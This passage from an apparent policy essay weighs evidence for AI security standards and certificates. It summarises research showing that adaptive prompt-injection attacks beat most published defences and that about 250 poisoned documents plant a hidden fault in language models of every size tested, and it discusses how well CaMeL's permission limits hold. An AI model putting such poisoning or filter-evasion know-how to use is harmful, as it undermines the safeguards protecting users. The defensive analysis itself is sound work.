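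That order makes sense as long as someone checks what the old tools miss. Respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for the software that connects an agent to its tools, the text passing through the agent, and the credentials it uses. They were also most worried about the text and the credentials. Fewer than half the organisations made their head of security primarily accountable for AI security decisions, and one in eight had not decided who was accountable. A company in that position could own a suitable tool for restricting its mail assistant but have nobody responsible for setting it up.

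### What Cyber Essentials can teach

EN 304 223 is only a year old, so older schemes have longer records of results. One of these, Cyber Essentials, is a UK government-backed certificate that covers five basic technical areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and software updates. Organisations assess themselves and an outside body verifies their answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

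In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation*, published the same day, combines several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 study of weaknesses that attackers could reach over the internet | The controls dealt with 99% of them; without the controls, none | It examined weaknesses, not the attacks that organisations suffered |
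| Insurance claims from 2022 | 80% fewer claims than from organisations with the same policy and no certificate | Certified organisations may have been more careful already |
| Insurance figure in the minister's speech | 92% less likely to make a claim | The same |
| Survey of 606 current and former certificate holders | 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats | Organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident |

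Selection bias could produce a large gap in the insurance figures even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim each year, with or without a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are careful and only 10% of uncertified firms are, then 1.4% of certified firms will claim, against 4.6% of the others. Certified firms would be 70% less likely to claim, entirely because careful firms were more likely to get certified.

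This is a realistic concern for Cyber Essentials. Certificate holders told the evaluators that they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. The evaluators noted that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security, and also suspected overconfidence. However, 35% of the users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those organisations did not all choose the scheme out of caution, so a study comparing their claims before and after the contract requirement would be more convincing.

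Selection can also make a useful measure look harmful. In the breaches survey, 35% of large businesses held Cyber Essentials, against 5% of businesses overall, and 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, against 43% overall. A likely explanation for the higher rate of reported attacks is that large businesses have more staff to target and are better at noticing attacks. But a comparison of certified and uncertified businesses that didn't allow for size might suggest that certificates attract attackers. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple statistical relationships can lead to spurious results of this kind.

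Timing causes a similar problem because firms often spend on security after an incident. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* addresses this by applying an instrumental variable to a survey of Israeli firms. The method requires a variable that affects a firm's security precautions without otherwise changing its chance of an incident, and the researchers used answers to questions about a cyber security directive. They report a causal link between security investment and incidents, which they believe nobody had established before. The result is about security investment in general, so it can't show whether a particular certificate is worth having.

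A trial would give a clearer answer about whether certification reduces insurance claims. The government could offer free certification to small businesses chosen by lottery and compare their claims with those of the businesses not chosen. The lottery would make careful firms about equally common in both groups. The same design would work for EN 304 223 once assessors have an agreed method.

Research on individual controls is more useful to a company with a limited budget. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that tested security measures against real outcomes or other data. Attack surface management (finding and reducing what outsiders can reach) was consistently the most effective measure, and installing security updates quickly was second. Neither is specific to AI. For the translation company, they would mean shutting down a forgotten test server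 that still holds a copy of the model, and keeping the software around the model up to date.

### What studies of ISO/IEC 27001 measure

Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 certificates concerns their commercial value. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements and found that share prices reacted positively. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) looked for similar reactions to Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001. A higher share price may mean that investors expect fewer breaches or that they expect the company to win more contracts.

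Certified companies use the certificate to attract customers. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026) studied the websites of 97 Finnish technology firms, of which 35 held the certificate, and found that the certified firms publicised it on their websites and in annual reports and press releases. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed organisations about why they adopted the standard, what effects they experienced and what obstacles they met. The answers can help a manager plan the work, but a manager's impression that security has improved is much weaker evidence than a count of successful attacks.

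The evaluation of Cyber Essentials tests more directly what an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate guarantees. Among 53 organisations with that certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic sets of controls. That is only about 22 organisations, and they assessed themselves. Some may have had good reasons for not meeting them all, like the manufacturer in the breaches survey whose machines depend on old software that would not meet the rules. ISO/IEC 27001 allows such exceptions.

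If a certified organisation can lack some of the most basic and best understood controls, buyers of AI systems can't assume from its certificate that it has the newer ones, such as tests with hidden instructions. Buyers still need to see the test results.

### Filters and training against prompt injection

The results of tests of defences against prompt injection depend heavily on how hard the attackers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against prompt injection and attempts to make a model break its safety rules, including defences that train the model and defences that filter its inputs. For most of the 12, the original publications reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

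The original tests had mostly used fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones. They measured whether a defence could stop attacks not designed specifically for it, which is a reasonable test of protection against careless or automated attempts. The later tests are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with time and money. They don't show how many attacks succeed in daily use, because most attackers will not make that much effort, and developers have released new models and defences since October 2025.

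A filter's success rate can also overstate the protection it gives, because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of hostile emails to the mail assistant, and an attacker sends 300 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. A company should therefore ask a supplier how the filter performs against repeated attempts, and whether the testers knew which filter they were trying to get past.

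Companies also have doubts about their existing filters. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* describes a Check Point survey in which only 22% of respondents rated their current web application firewalls as effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false alarms. These firewalls screen traffic to websites and other online services. The figures are opinions rather than test results, and Check Point sells security products, but the results are consistent with prompt injection being hard to filter because a hostile instruction can be an ordinary English sentence.

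The results affect how much a buyer should rely on ETSI's requirement for "checks and sanitisation". An assessor could confirm that a filter is running, but if the test used only familiar attacks, the filter might still fail against one designed to defeat it. TS 104 216 would be much more useful if it required testers to adapt their attacks to the defence and report how many attempts they made.

Filters can still be worth buying. They stop some attacks and alert the security team, and an attacker who has to send hundreds of emails is easier to notice than one who sends just one. But a company should not rely on a filter alone to protect its invoices from a stranger's email.

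### Checking and tracing training data

Before October 2025, researchers usually assumed that poisoning a language model required controlling a certain percentage of its training data. This would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

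They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They added small numbers of documents designed to give each model a hidden fault, and about 250 were enough at every model size. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the dataset, the largest dataset would have needed about 43 times as many of these documents as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models, as the translation company does with its web pages.

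The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the main experiments used a simple fault, so the results don't show how many documents it would take to plant a subtle one in a much larger model. They still greatly weaken the argument that a dataset is safe because it is big.

They also show the limits of checking a sample by hand. Suppose the translation company has collected 10 million web pages, 250 of which are bad, and its staff read 4,000 at random, the minimum sample of training items that China's TC260 set in 2024. The sample has only about a 10% chance of containing any of the bad pages. The staff would then have to recognise a bad page, which could be difficult if the only change is a missing "not".

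Souly and colleagues measured an attack, so their study can't establish how well provenance records work as a defence. With these records, the company could remove the bad pages quickly if all 250 came from one site, but would need much longer if the attacker had spread them across 250 sites.

Controls before training need to check the whole dataset for suspicious patterns, since a small sample will probably miss them. There is less evidence for these controls, and Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences. Meanwhile, a company that needs high assurance for medical leaflets could train on a smaller collection from publishers it trusts, though the model would know fewer everyday phrases.

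Many organisations would struggle even with simpler kinds of tracing. In Check Point's survey, 44% could not track where sensitive data goes once it enters an AI workflow, and another 17% were unsure. The survey question covered organisations' own data rather than the origin of training data, but a company that cannot track its own data is unlikely to have good records of web pages used for training.

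### Limiting what an agent can do

Removing a permission works whatever the attacker writes, so the main thing to measure is how much useful work the company loses. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested CaMeL, a system that limits an agent without disabling its tools entirely. CaMeL plans the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so text in an email can't add a step. It also restricts where each piece of data may go.

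The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. The agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that the rules would hold. An agent with no such protection completed 84%, so the protected agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

The guarantee is limited to what the rules cover, and someone has to write those rules. A rule that lets the assistant send invoices to any address in the company's contacts would fail if an attacker's address was already there. The system also doesn't stop hostile text from distorting an answer. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, an email could still mislead the assistant about what the email says, though it couldn't make the assistant forward anything. Office workers will also make requests that nobody planned for and that aren't in a benchmark's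 fixed list of tasks.

This is still the most encouraging of the three measures, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Neither NIST's AC-6 nor ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 calls for anything as elaborate as CaMeL, but a company could get some of the benefit by requiring the user's approval before the mail assistant sends anything to a new address.

Few organisations seem satisfied with their AI controls. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. The 87% figure is hard to interpret, since careful managers may notice gaps that others miss. But together with Zeltser's finding about agents' credentials, the survey suggests that many companies have given agents access before deciding how to limit it.

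### Would a standard have prevented these incidents?

Two of the incidents in Garraghan's 2024 review make a useful comparison, although both happened before ETSI wrote its baseline.

In the PyTorch incident, people who installed a preview version of the machine learning library received a malicious package in place of a genuine one that the library needed. A company would probably have avoided this by following two ordinary security practices: accepting packages only from approved sources and keeping preview versions away from important systems. ETSI's Principle 7, on supply chains, supports both, but it is so general that the company could have claimed to conform without doing either. More detailed guidance on secure software development would have helped more than a standard on AI.

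In the second incident, a $77 million fraud in China, criminals fooled the face recognition in a local tax system. This time the model itself failed. ETSI's baseline would have required the developer to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and the operator to test it before use. That might have prevented the fraud if the testers had tried the same kind of deception, but if they had tried only printed photographs, the system could have passed and still been fooled.

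A conventional control might have limited the loss. If the tax system had required separate proof of identity before a large transaction, the criminals would have had to defeat two checks. They were well organised and might have managed it, but the operator wouldn't have been relying entirely on a model's check of a face.

Hindsight makes this kind of analysis too generous to standards, because anyone who knows how an attack worked can find a provision that seems to cover it. A fairer test would be to give assessors a description of the system as it was before the attack, without telling them what happened, and see whether the standard leads them to the weakness. If five out of ten assessors found it with EN 304 223 and two out of ten found it without, that would be evidence that the standard helps.

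### Compliance without security

The law firm Mishcon de Reya welcomed the UK's implementation guide as a very positive step in *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025). But it also raised the main objection to standards, that organisations have been able to comply fully with them and still have poor security. It added that compliance can make security worse when it becomes a goal in its own right, especially if compliance and security share a budget. Small companies may also find the guide's suggested controls difficult.

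The firm bases this on its own experience and gives no figures, but the organisations that hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and lack basic controls are a good example of what it describes. ETSI's baseline allows the same problem. A start-up with ten days for security work could use eight of them to write threat assessments and training material, leaving too little time to restrict its chatbot's access to customer records. Its paperwork would look better than that of a competitor that restricted access first and left the documents until last.

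Defenders of baselines can reply that a baseline only has to remove common failures. One transport company in the breaches survey compared Cyber Essentials to locking the door when leaving the house, and many businesses don't take such basic precautions. Only 34% had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, although quick updates came second in Woods and Seymour's ranking. 47% required two-factor authentication, and 24% had controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials. A standard that got the others to adopt these measures would prevent a lot of harm, even if it did nothing about sophisticated attacks.

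This strongly supports requirements that name a common failure and a remedy that works. In AI security, limited permissions and published hashes come closest. It gives little support to a requirement to "withstand" attacks, because companies have no simple remedy to adopt, or to requirements that a company can meet by writing a document. Filters and training are not yet reliable enough against prompt injection, so a baseline should be most specific about limiting what the model can access.

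The amount a standard asks for also matters. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes how researchers at Indiana University's CACR designed security assessments for local governments. They decided that they could not reasonably adopt any existing control standard in full, so they looked for systematic studies and built a more manageable standard around them. Standards bodies could do something similar for AI by marking a handful of provisions for organisations to complete first.
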